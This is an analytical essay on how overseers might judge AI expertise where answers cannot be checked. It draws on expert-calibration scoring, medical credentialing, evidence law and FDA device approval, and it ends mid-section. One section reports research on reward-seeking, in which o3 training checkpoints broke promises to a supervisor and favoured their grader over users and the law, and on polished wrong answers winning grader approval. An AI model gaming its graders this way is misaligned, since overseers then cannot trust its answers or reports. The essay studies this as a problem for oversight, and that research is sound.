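Software does have one advantage in irregular environments, because mechanical rules can pick up weak cues and apply them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared such rules with clinicians' judgments. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. But the rules were still often wrong, so an AI system could beat the experts on a long-range question without being accurate enough to deserve deference.

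The two conditions are most useful for ruling systems out. If nobody can say what feedback could have taught a model to answer some type of question, fluent or confident answers are no reason to think it has learned to. Kahneman and Klein conclude that even professionals can't tell their sound intuitions from their faulty ones by how confident they feel.

### Scoring experts on seed questions

In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts answer the target questions, which nobody can settle yet, along with seed questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. Their measured performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their answers to the target questions get. Analysts have used the model to estimate quantities such as the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise.

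For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the high one 95% of the time. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the scoring. The analyst first computes

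2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that the expert's ranges are almost certainly wrong.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score:

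Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible range that interval k takes up. The analyst averages the result over the questions. The plausible range runs from the lowest value anyone gave to the highest, plus a margin of 10% at each end. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose the clinic wants to know how many of its patients will need laser eye treatment in the next ten years. It asks two eye specialists and a language model ten seed questions. For a calibrated source, the four intervals would contain 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values on average.

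| Source | True values in each interval | Calibration | Share of plausible range between low and high values | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | half | 0.37 | 45% |
| Specialist B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | a quarter | 0.95 | 55% |
| Model | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | a tenth | 1.76 | 0% |

The model's ranges are the narrowest, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so with a cutoff of 0.05 the model gets no weight. If A puts the chance of more than 100 treatments at 60%, B at 30% and the model at 2%, the weighted answer is 43%, while a plain average would be 31%.

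The difference between scores of 0.83 and 0.39 means less than it seems to. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with these scores whose answers differed only in four middle values, all of which the lower-scoring expert got exactly right. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not making finer distinctions. In studies before 2006, 73% of 322 human experts scored below that level.

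*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) collected the results of 33 later studies. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in all but one study on the seed questions used to set the weights. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had the better combined score on this test in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Its calibration was somewhat worse than that of equal weighting, but its ranges were about twice as informative.

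This is a good record, but one of the two investigators invented the method, and the record comes entirely from seed questions. Analysts rarely learn the true answers to the target questions, so they have to assume that experts who do well on the seeds also do well on the targets. Hanea and Nane therefore recommend seeds on the same subject and in the same format as the targets, preferably about results that will come out soon after the experts have answered. For a language model, the results should at least be newer than its training data, or it could get a large weight just by having memorized them.

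The seed questions should also be varied. If they all depend on the same thing, such as one indicator measured in several regions, an unexpected event can move all the true values together, and an expert who was wrong only about that event looks wrong about everything. Calleo (2026) measures the effect of this dependence in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

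Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied the idea to seven language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They replaced Cooke's two scores with a logarithmic scoring rule, used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds, and tested the weighted panel on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the weighted panel was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a plain average and 88.0% for the best single model. The weighting mostly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. The questions treated as unknown came from the same exams as the seeds, so the experiment doesn't test whether the weights would suit questions that have no answer key.

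*Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes closer to Cooke's purpose because it uses language models to estimate risks that are hard to measure. It tested the models by having them predict how often an AI agent would succeed on each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the other agents' results. The two leading models' predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.91 or higher on all three. That is impressive, but predicting one agent's result from those of about twenty similar agents is much easier than estimating the risk of an attack that has never happened.

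### Discrimination and consistency

If there are no suitable seed questions either, an overseer can still look for patterns in the judgments themselves. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed that a good judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their index is a ratio:

discrimination ÷ inconsistency

They left open how to measure the two quantities. One simple choice is to have a judge rate every case twice and divide the variance of the cases' average ratings by the average variance between repeated ratings of the same case. Suppose two judges rate the urgency of four referrals from 0 to 100, without realising that each referral appears twice:

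| Referral | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 24 | 20, 40 |
| 2 | 40, 36 | 50, 30 |
| 3 | 60, 64 | 50, 70 |
| 4 | 80, 76 | 80, 60 |

Judge A's averages have a variance of 619 and A's repeated ratings have a variance of 8, so the ratio is about 77. For Judge B, the variances are 333 and 200, so the ratio is about 1.7. B's two ratings of the same referral differ by 20 points, so B can't be giving the right answers reliably, whatever they are.

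Consistency can greatly improve accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The investigator fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and the formulas were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used only the clinicians' knowledge, but applied it the same way each time.

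The index gives high scores to judges who are consistent but mistaken, a well-known flaw. If Judge A had reversed the scale, giving the most urgent referral the lowest rating, the ratio would still be 77. A program that rated referrals by the length of the letter would always give the same referral the same rating, so its ratio would be infinite.

This flaw is worse for software than for people. A developer can set a language model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same text, which removes the inconsistency without improving the judgment. The tester should therefore reword each case instead of repeating it, so that the index's denominator measures how much the model responds to irrelevant changes. Even then, the index can only rule out a system as an expert.

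### Expert consensus as the standard

The usual substitute for an answer key is what experts agree on. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a careful way to produce one. They interviewed senior experts about how they evaluate AI-written answers, turned the interviews into written standards, and had other experts use those standards to label answers. They then built an AI judge to reproduce the labels.

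They tried this on answers about the news. Two experts independently labelled each item, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The investigators measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. It was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether an answer was neutral, and 0.65 for which way a slanted answer leaned, just below their minimum of 0.67. The AI judge matched the final labels well, with an F1 score of 0.86 on neutrality. (F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds.)

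Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to design their own rubrics for source quality, without the experts' standards or labels. These rubrics matched the experts' labels for bad sources much less closely than a judge built from the experts' rules did. The researchers conclude that capability alone can't replace expert guidance. But they measured agreement against the experts' own labels, so the judge built from the experts' rules was always likely to do better. The result shows that the agents didn't guess the experts' rules, but it doesn't show whose rules were better.

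The paper acknowledges that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might have produced different labels. It also notes that settling every disagreement hides cases where the right answer is that experts disagree. An overseer could keep the original votes and check whether a system is less confident on the questions that split the panel.

A system loses marks whenever it is right and the panel is wrong, as it would with a single specialist's answer key, so agreement can never show that it is better than the panel. But experts can sometimes recognise a better answer that they couldn't have produced. Kahneman and Klein mention that other chess grandmasters could see that Fischer's and Kasparov's ideas were right once someone led them through the moves. In the physics study described earlier, specialists accepted corrections to their own solutions. A panel could likewise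 reconsider each disagreement after reading the reasons on both sides, without knowing which side is the AI system's. This works for a chess move or a calculation because the reasons are easy to verify, but on the fifteen-year plan the panel might just choose the side that is written more persuasively.

### Answers that please the grader

Persuasion can become a serious problem when developers train models on the approval of human or AI graders, as they often do. Suppose graders approve every right answer to a hard question, but catch 60% of the errors in plainly written answers and only 20% of those in polished ones. A model that writes plainly and is right half the time would have 70% of its answers approved. A model that writes polished answers and is right only 40% of the time would have 88% approved. Training on approval would favour the second model, although it is wrong more often.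 This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the model having any representation of the graders.

If similar graders then evaluate the finished model, they will miss the same errors. An overseer can estimate the size of the problem by planting answers that are known to be wrong. If graders approve 60% of the planted answers and 90% of the model's, the model's true accuracy *a* satisfies

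a + (1 − a) × 0.6 = 0.9

so it is 75%. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own, which may be optimistic if training has selected for errors that graders miss.

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what they intend.

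Investigators from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model gives more weight to its grader's preferences or to those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it had learned about them. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are reversed. If both copies behave as their grader prefers, the model is giving the grader more weight than the leadership.

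They first checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please a user, a grader or the leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, though it had trouble with the user-pleasing model. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

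| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents said about the grader. The same trend appeared with harmless coding style choices. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

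The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used. Training on synthetic documents may also have changed the models in ways other than giving them information about graders. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so it would be hard to interpret a failure to find reward-seeking in another model. Still, the gap between the early and late versions is large, and it appeared again in a test about falsifying records.

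### From checkable to uncheckable questions

People disagree about whether a system that does well on checkable questions will also do well on questions that can't be checked. The optimistic case is that both kinds require much of the same skill. Noticing a contradiction or a missing alternative helps with both proofs and policies, and people trust distinguished scientists on questions that no experiment has settled. Scores on different AI benchmarks also correlate strongly, as described earlier, but those benchmarks all had some way of scoring the answers.

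In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) are less optimistic. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Such a gap would follow from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because training gives the best feedback where a program can check the answer. TasteVal's result on choosing experiments is encouraging for the optimists, but its tasks also had a numerical score.

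Studies of human experts also support the pessimists. Kahneman and Klein think skill is usually "fractionated", meaning professionals are expert at some parts of their job and not at others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed and have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. If people can have one skill without a closely related one, a good record in mathematics is weak evidence about judgment in ethics.

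Reward-seeking weakens the inference further. A model trained to give true answers and a model trained to give whatever answers a grader will mark as correct give the same answers on questions the grader can check, so even a million right answers to those questions would not help an overseer tell which model it has. The two models differ only on questions the grader can't check, which are the questions where the overseer wants to defer to the model.

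A partial test is to use questions that someone can settle now but that probably could not be settled during the model's training. The clinic might find 200 decisions about frail patients whose results are in an unpublished ten-year audit, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 200 dose calculations. Specialists should answer both sets, since the audit questions may simply be harder. If specialists score 90% on the dose calculations and 80% on the audit questions, while the model scores 95% and 65%, the model's skill has not carried over well. If the model's accuracy drops no more than the specialists' does, that is evidence for the optimists, but only about questions that an audit can eventually answer.

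The stakes are especially high in proposals to have AI systems do research on AI safety. Researchers can check some of that work, for example by planting sabotage in a set of programs and counting how much of it a new monitor catches. But they may also want to know whether a safety method that works on current models will work on a far more capable one, and they might have to rely on the system's answer before they could test it. Højmark and colleagues name automated AI research as one of the settings they ultimately care about, and acknowledge that their short programming tasks are quite different from it. A system's success at building monitors would be a good reason to let it build more of them, but a much weaker reason to trust its predictions about far more capable models.

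## How professions qualify human experts

Hospitals rely on judgments that nobody can check against a known answer. When a doctor relaxes the blood-sugar target of a frail 84-year-old, no colleague independently works out the right target. The hospital relies on the doctor's qualifications, although no examiner tested the doctor on that decision. Before copying this arrangement for an AI system, an overseer would benefit from knowing what each qualification is evidence of and how much of that evidence depends on the candidate being a person.

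### One physician's path

Consider an American internist, a specialist in adult medicine, who supervises the diabetes clinic's nurses. Several organisations had to approve the internist along the way, and they looked at different things:

| Stage | What happens | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school | Four years at a school that an outside body has accredited | The doctor has studied the whole field, and teachers have had years to notice serious problems |
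| Licensing exam | The three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), with a pass mark from a method such as Angoff's | Enough medical knowledge, and the ability to apply it to written cases |
| Residency | Three years of treating patients under supervision that gradually loosens | Success at the real work, as many supervisors saw it |
| Specialty certification | A further exam from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) | Deeper knowledge of one specialty |
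| Hospital privileges | A committee lists the procedures the internist may perform there | Recent experience with those procedures |
| Renewal | Continuing education, further assessments and a periodic review of privileges | Knowledge that is still current |
| Discipline | A licensing authority investigates complaints and can restrict or remove the licence | No serious problem that anyone has reported and proved |

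An American medical licence is so broad that an internist could legally operate on a patient's eyes. In practice hospitals prevent this, because a committee grants each doctor privileges only for named procedures, often after a colleague has watched the doctor do the first few. Privileges are the closest thing in medicine to a testable claim that a doctor can do a particular task in a particular setting.

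Professional discipline depends on complaints. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, explain that North American authorities investigate every written complaint and settle most of them with education, cautions or warnings. The most serious go to a formal hearing, where a doctor can lose their licence. Britain has a similar system. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, found that 6,158 of the 380,583 doctors on the register had sanctions between 2008 and early 2017, and only 680 of them lost their registration. A clean record is weak evidence of skill because more than 98% of doctors have one and patients can't complain about mistakes they never discover.

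### Entrusting one task at a time

During residency, supervisors have to decide how much each trainee may do alone. Many programmes organise these decisions around entrustable professional activities, an idea that the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. Each activity is a unit of real work, such as treating a patient with dangerously high blood sugar, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown they can do it. For each one, supervisors place the trainee on a scale:

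1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee does the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee works alone, with a supervisor who can come quickly.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

In the second year of residency, our internist might have been at level 4 for adjusting insulin on the ward and level 2 for inserting a line into a large vein. Supervisors also consider whether a trainee admits mistakes and asks for help in time. This is essential at level 3, where the supervisor is down the corridor and can help only if the trainee calls.

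These decisions rest on few cases. Suppose a resident inserts 20 lines without a serious complication. By the calculation behind the rule of 3, the resident's true complication rate could be as high as 14%, which no hospital would accept. The supervisor may still be right to sign the resident off, because earlier residents with the same training and a similar record turned out to be safe. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new kind of AI system, so an overseer would learn much less from 20 good cases.

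### Whether credentials predict results

If medical exams measure something useful, doctors who score higher should have better results years later. Tamblyn and colleagues followed doctors in Ontario and Quebec for up to 12 years after a clinical skills exam, and Wakeford and colleagues matched British doctors' specialty exam marks with later sanctions. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Pennsylvania hospital records that John Norcini's team had assembled. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* summarises a study, led by Bradley Gray, of newly trained hospital internists.

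| Study | Doctors | Scores compared | Difference in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn and colleagues | 3,424 | Communication scores two standard deviations apart | 38% more upheld complaints against the lower scorers |
| Wakeford and colleagues | 17,365 to 37,358, depending on the exam | 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles | Lower scorers about 12 times as likely to receive a sanction |
| Abulela and colleagues | 1,744 | Average USMLE scores one standard deviation apart | 6% lower odds of dying in hospital for the higher scorers' patients |
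| Gray's study, as ABIM reports it | 6,898 | Top and bottom quarters on the certification exam | 8% fewer deaths within seven days for the higher scorers' patients |

Norcini's team had earlier analysed 196,881 of the Pennsylvania hospital stays and found nearly the same reduction in the odds of death, 5.5%. The pattern is consistent, but the effect on any one patient is small. In Abulela and colleagues' data, 2.7% of 150,907 patients died, so 6% lower odds means about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.9. That difference would matter a great deal across a country, though a single clinic could never detect it. In Abulela and colleagues' model, the doctor accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death and the hospital for 12%.

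The scores are also poor predictors of which individual doctors will receive a sanction. About 1% of British doctors receive one at some point in their careers. If the twelvefold difference applied to that figure, roughly 2.8% of doctors near the bottom of the range would receive a sanction, compared with 0.2% near the top. A hospital that rejected everyone near the bottom would therefore turn away more than 30 doctors for each one who would go on to receive a sanction.

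None of these studies assigned patients to doctors at random. Doctors with high scores may get jobs at better-staffed hospitals. Abulela and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and illnesses but had no data on staffing or on how long each doctor had practised. The Pennsylvania data exclude candidates who never passed, which probably makes the association look weaker than it would be among everyone who sat the exam. People at the organisations that run the exams wrote or co-wrote three of the four studies, and those organisations benefit from findings that exams work.

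Exam scores may predict a doctor's results for reasons other than the knowledge tested. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, found that people who do well in medical school exams tend to do well in later ones, so a score may partly reflect lasting traits such as diligence. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that studying medicine successfully and behaving well as a doctor draw on similar psychological processes. If so, an exam predicts conduct partly because of the traits of the people who pass it. That would not be a reason to expect good conduct from a language model that learned the answers from textbooks.

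Most of this evidence is about scores, but a credential is either held or not. Abulela and colleagues found no significant difference between doctors with and without board certification, though their estimate favoured certification and was too uncertain to settle the question. Wakeford and colleagues found that the risk of a sanction fell steadily as marks rose, across the whole range. These data therefore don't show a natural pass mark, and examiners have to choose one according to how much risk they will accept.

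An exam's predictive value also depends on what it tests. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that in Tamblyn and colleagues' cohort, multiple-choice scores were associated with complaints overall but not with complaints about communication or quality of care. In the British data, clinical exams predicted sanctions better than written ones. The United States nevertheless dropped its national clinical skills exam in 2021, after critics objected to its cost and to the lack of evidence that it made patients safer.

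In Gray's study, supervisors' ratings predicted patient deaths less well than exam results did. Residency programmes rate trainees on "milestones", which describe general abilities such as medical knowledge and professionalism. These ratings had no clear association with deaths. The 95% confidence interval for high compared with low ratings ran from 5% fewer deaths to 11% more, which excludes a benefit as large as the 8% reduction estimated for the exam.

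One likely reason is that supervisors give nearly everyone at the same stage the same rating. *Comparison of internal medicine applicant and resident characteristics with performance* followed 89 residents at one programme. Their average rating rose from 3.36 in the first year to 4.14 in the third, when the standard deviation was only 0.15. At the programme in *Resident dashboards*, supervisors fill in a rating form after every rotation, and the forms together cover 22 milestones. A busy supervisor could easily get into the habit of giving everyone the marks expected for their year. An institution that asks staff to rate an AI system every month should watch for the same habit.

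In some fields, credentials barely predict accuracy. In the long study of political forecasting that Kahneman and Klein cite, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that doctorates and years of experience made little difference to accuracy, and that the experts journalists consulted most did somewhat worse than their less famous colleagues.

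Medical exams can test knowledge of treatments with measured effects, while a political scientist can earn a doctorate and build a television career without anyone scoring their forecasts. Journalists also have reasons to prefer a confident, quotable expert to an accurate one. A credential, or an AI system's popularity, is evidence of expertise only if the people who grant it reward accuracy.

### How courts examine an expert

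American federal courts assess an expert witness's testimony as well as their credentials. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness needs suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the witness must also show that the testimony will probably help the jury, and that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges questions to ask about a method, including whether it can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it and what its error rate is.

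Suppose our internist testifies that a drug damaged a patient's kidneys. The internist meets the first requirement by being qualified, but still has to explain how they ruled out other causes and why that method is reliable. A hospital grants privileges for a class of future cases, whereas a court examines the reasoning behind one opinion. The court's approach seems easier to apply to AI because it relies less on assumptions about what qualified people are like. But the judge is usually a novice in Goldman's sense and may struggle to tell a good method from a bad one.

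Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness relies on an AI tool, but the rules leave a gap when someone without expertise reports what an AI system produced. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

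The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released a draft in August 2025, and its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided to consult technology experts before asking for more comments.

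Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The effort may end without a rule, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

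The revised draft is still a useful list of what a careful institution might ask. Its explanatory note tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it;
- whether the other side can get enough information about how it works;
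- whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. If nobody can explain that, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that its measured error rate is low. The committee's approach is a compromise between the two sides in the dispute over whether reliability is enough.

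Furman also reports the committee's concern that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. A lawyer can expose a human expert's bias or carelessness by asking questions in front of the jury. With software, the other side could run a test that is impossible with a human witness: change one fact in the original prompt, run the system a thousand times and count how often the conclusion changes. They would need access to the same version of the system, which the draft note also asks judges to consider.

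### Which inferences fail for AI systems

There are proposals to license some AI systems much as boards license doctors. A doctor's licence is informative partly because examiners can assume certain facts about people, usually without stating them. Several of those facts don't hold for software.

The assumption that untested skills come with tested ones is less reliable than it seems, even for doctors. In Tamblyn and colleagues' study, the correlation between communication scores and written exam scores was only 0.23 after correction for measurement error. Most doctors can both prescribe a drug and talk to a patient because their training makes them practise both, not because people who are good at one are reliably good at the other. A language model may have trained extensively in one and little in the other, so an overseer should follow the entrustment scale and judge each task separately.

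Doctors' abilities also change slowly, so it is reasonable to wait years before testing them again. A developer can replace a model overnight, and the new version may be better on average but worse at the clinic's task. An unchanged model won't forget anything, but it also won't learn about a new drug unless someone supplies the information. An overseer should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model or medical knowledge changes, even if the model passed recently.

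Different doctors tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a doctor with a 5% chance of misreading a new dosing guideline. If the doctors' errors are independent, about 50 clinics will give the wrong dose, and the number will nearly always be between 36 and 64. If all the clinics instead use the same model, and it has a 5% chance of misreading the guideline the same way everywhere, the expected number is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that no clinic gives the wrong dose and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

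Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. A hospital can see that one doctor's patients do worse than those of colleagues, but when every clinic uses the same model, there are no results from other models to compare. The authorities might also hesitate to withdraw the model, because that would interrupt care at 1,000 clinics at once, whereas suspending one doctor causes little disruption. Doctors share some mistakes too, since they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. A group of clinics could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using models from different developers, if testing shows that those models make different mistakes.

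The last difference is what happens to the expert after a mistake. A careless doctor may be sued or lose their licence or the respect of colleagues, and knows this when deciding whether to ask for help. A model has no licence or savings to lose. Its developer does have money and a reputation at risk, and the eye system's manufacturer has accepted liability by contract. These risks give a developer reason to test carefully before release. But they don't make the system pause over a difficult patient, as a doctor afraid of a mistake might, so the developer has to build in that caution and the overseer has to test for it.

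### What testers can do only with software

Against these disadvantages, testers can examine an AI system far more thoroughly than any doctor. The Canadian skills exam had 20 simulated patients, and examiners scored communication on only three or four of them. The reliability of those scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflected real differences between candidates, was between 0.25 and 0.50. A standard formula predicts what would happen with *k* times as many cases:

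new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the present reliability. If four cases give a reliability of 0.4, reaching 0.9 would take 13.5 times as many, or 54 cases. At ten minutes each, every candidate would spend nine hours with actors, and the examiners would have to repeat this for thousands of candidates a year.

One set of tests covers every copy of an AI system that runs the same version with the same settings. If 1,000 clinics share the cost, they can afford an examination that would be far too expensive for a single doctor. Testers can run many copies in parallel, and fatigue doesn't affect the results. They can also use a fresh copy for each case, with no memory of earlier ones. A doctor given the same case twice, with only the patient's sex changed, would probably recognise it, but a fresh copy can't. Testers can therefore change one detail at a time to find out which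 one caused a mistake.

They can also rehearse emergencies that a resident might never see, such as ketoacidosis with nearly normal blood sugar. A tester can write 300 different versions of this case in a week. If the model handles them all safely, the rule of 3 gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate for similar cases.

These savings are largest when a program or an answer key can mark the results. Fifty-four conversations with real patients cost about as much for a model as for a doctor, and in the Oxford experiment, language models playing patients were a poor substitute for people. An overseer could use cheap automated tests to find where a system is weak, and reserve actors, patients and specialist graders for the tasks it seems ready to do alone.

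## How regulators approve diagnostic software

A regulator of medical software decides whether one version of a product is safe and effective for its intended use, which is a narrower decision than a hospital committee makes when it decides which procedures a doctor may perform there. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the eye system in 2018, the claim covered a single disease, so the agency did not have to judge whether the software was an expert on eyes. The system can send home a patient whose photograph shows signs of glaucoma and still be working as authorised, whereas an eye specialist who read the same photograph and didn't mention those signs would have made a serious mistake.

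Unlike a licensing board, the regulator therefore doesn't have to guess about untested skills. But each additional claim needs its own evidence, so a company that also wants to claim its software detects glaucoma has to run another study.

### Intended use and the three routes to market

In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators infer this intention from the label, the advertising and the company's other statements. The same language model can therefore be a device when sold for adjusting insulin but not when sold for drafting letters. Doctors may choose to use an authorised device for other purposes, but the maker may not promote those uses, and the FDA has not reviewed evidence for them.

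A company's route to market depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale:

| Route | When a company uses it | What it has to show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective | Laboratory tests, often on stored images, and sometimes a clinical study |
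| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate and nothing similar exists | General rules, plus any special ones the FDA sets for this type of device, are enough to make it safe and effective | Usually a clinical study |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | The device is safe and effective in its own right | Usually clinical trials |

The eye system took the De Novo route because it had no earlier autonomous diagnostic system to be compared with. A De Novo decision creates a category that later products can use for comparison. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a rival system called EyeArt received clearance in 2020, also based on a pivotal trial. The FDA can clear a long chain of products, each similar to one it cleared earlier. Standards can slip along the chain, as they can when a developer compares each version only with the previous one.

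The FDA keeps a public list of authorised devices that use AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries as of the 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology. Clearance is by far the most common route to authorisation. Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) attributes this to the streamlined clearance process.

Few of these devices had strong clinical evidence when they reached the market. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study by Siontis and colleagues of all 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had 510(k) clearance and 22 had come through De Novo. Public summaries reported a clinical performance study for about 56% of the devices and reported that almost a quarter had none. Only about 8% of the reported studies were prospective, which means roughly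 one device in twenty had a prospective study, and about 2% of the reported studies were randomised. Even a prospective study of accuracy doesn't show that patients end up healthier.

### The eye system's trial

By these standards, the eye system had unusually good evidence. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the system's operators completed standardised training before the study started. Participants were 22 to 84 years old, with a median age of 59. The investigators set targets in advance for sensitivity, specificity and imageability, which is the share of patients whose photographs the system could read.

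The Wisconsin graders used separate, wider pictures taken by certified photographers and rated each eye on a standard severity scale. A patient counted as ill if at least one eye reached level 35 or had diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. Because the graders had better pictures, the system was marked wrong for missing disease that its own photographs didn't show. If the graders had used the system's photographs instead, they might have missed the same damage near the edge of the retina, and the system's sensitivity would have looked higher.

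The system could read the photographs of 96.1% of patients. The published sensitivity and specificity describe only patients who got a result, so a clinic's real figures depend on what it does with the other 3.9%. If those patients are ill as often as everyone else, the results are:

| What the clinic does with unreadable cases | Ill patients referred | Healthy patients sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the count | 87.2% | 90.7% |
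| Refers them all to a specialist | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Sends them all home | 83.8% | 91.1% |

A clinic that sent home patients whose eye photographs were unreadable would fall below the trial's 85% target for sensitivity. The shortfall would be larger if these patients were ill more often than the others. That is plausible, because cataracts make an eye harder to photograph and are common in older people with diabetes. Referring these patients is safer but would add about 30 needless referrals per 1,000 patients.

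The trial was large enough to measure overall accuracy but too small to measure it precisely for smaller groups. African Americans, for example, made up 28.6% of the participants. If they had the disease as often as the others, about 57 of the 198 patients with the disease were African American, and an estimate of the system's sensitivity for them would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

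The system is now called LumineticsCore, and its manufacturer has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use it. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* uses data from practices to examine what helps them adopt it. Adoption matters because an accurate system helps only the patients it examines, but adoption is not evidence of accuracy. To get that evidence, clinics would have to re-examine some of the patients the system cleared.

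### Reader studies

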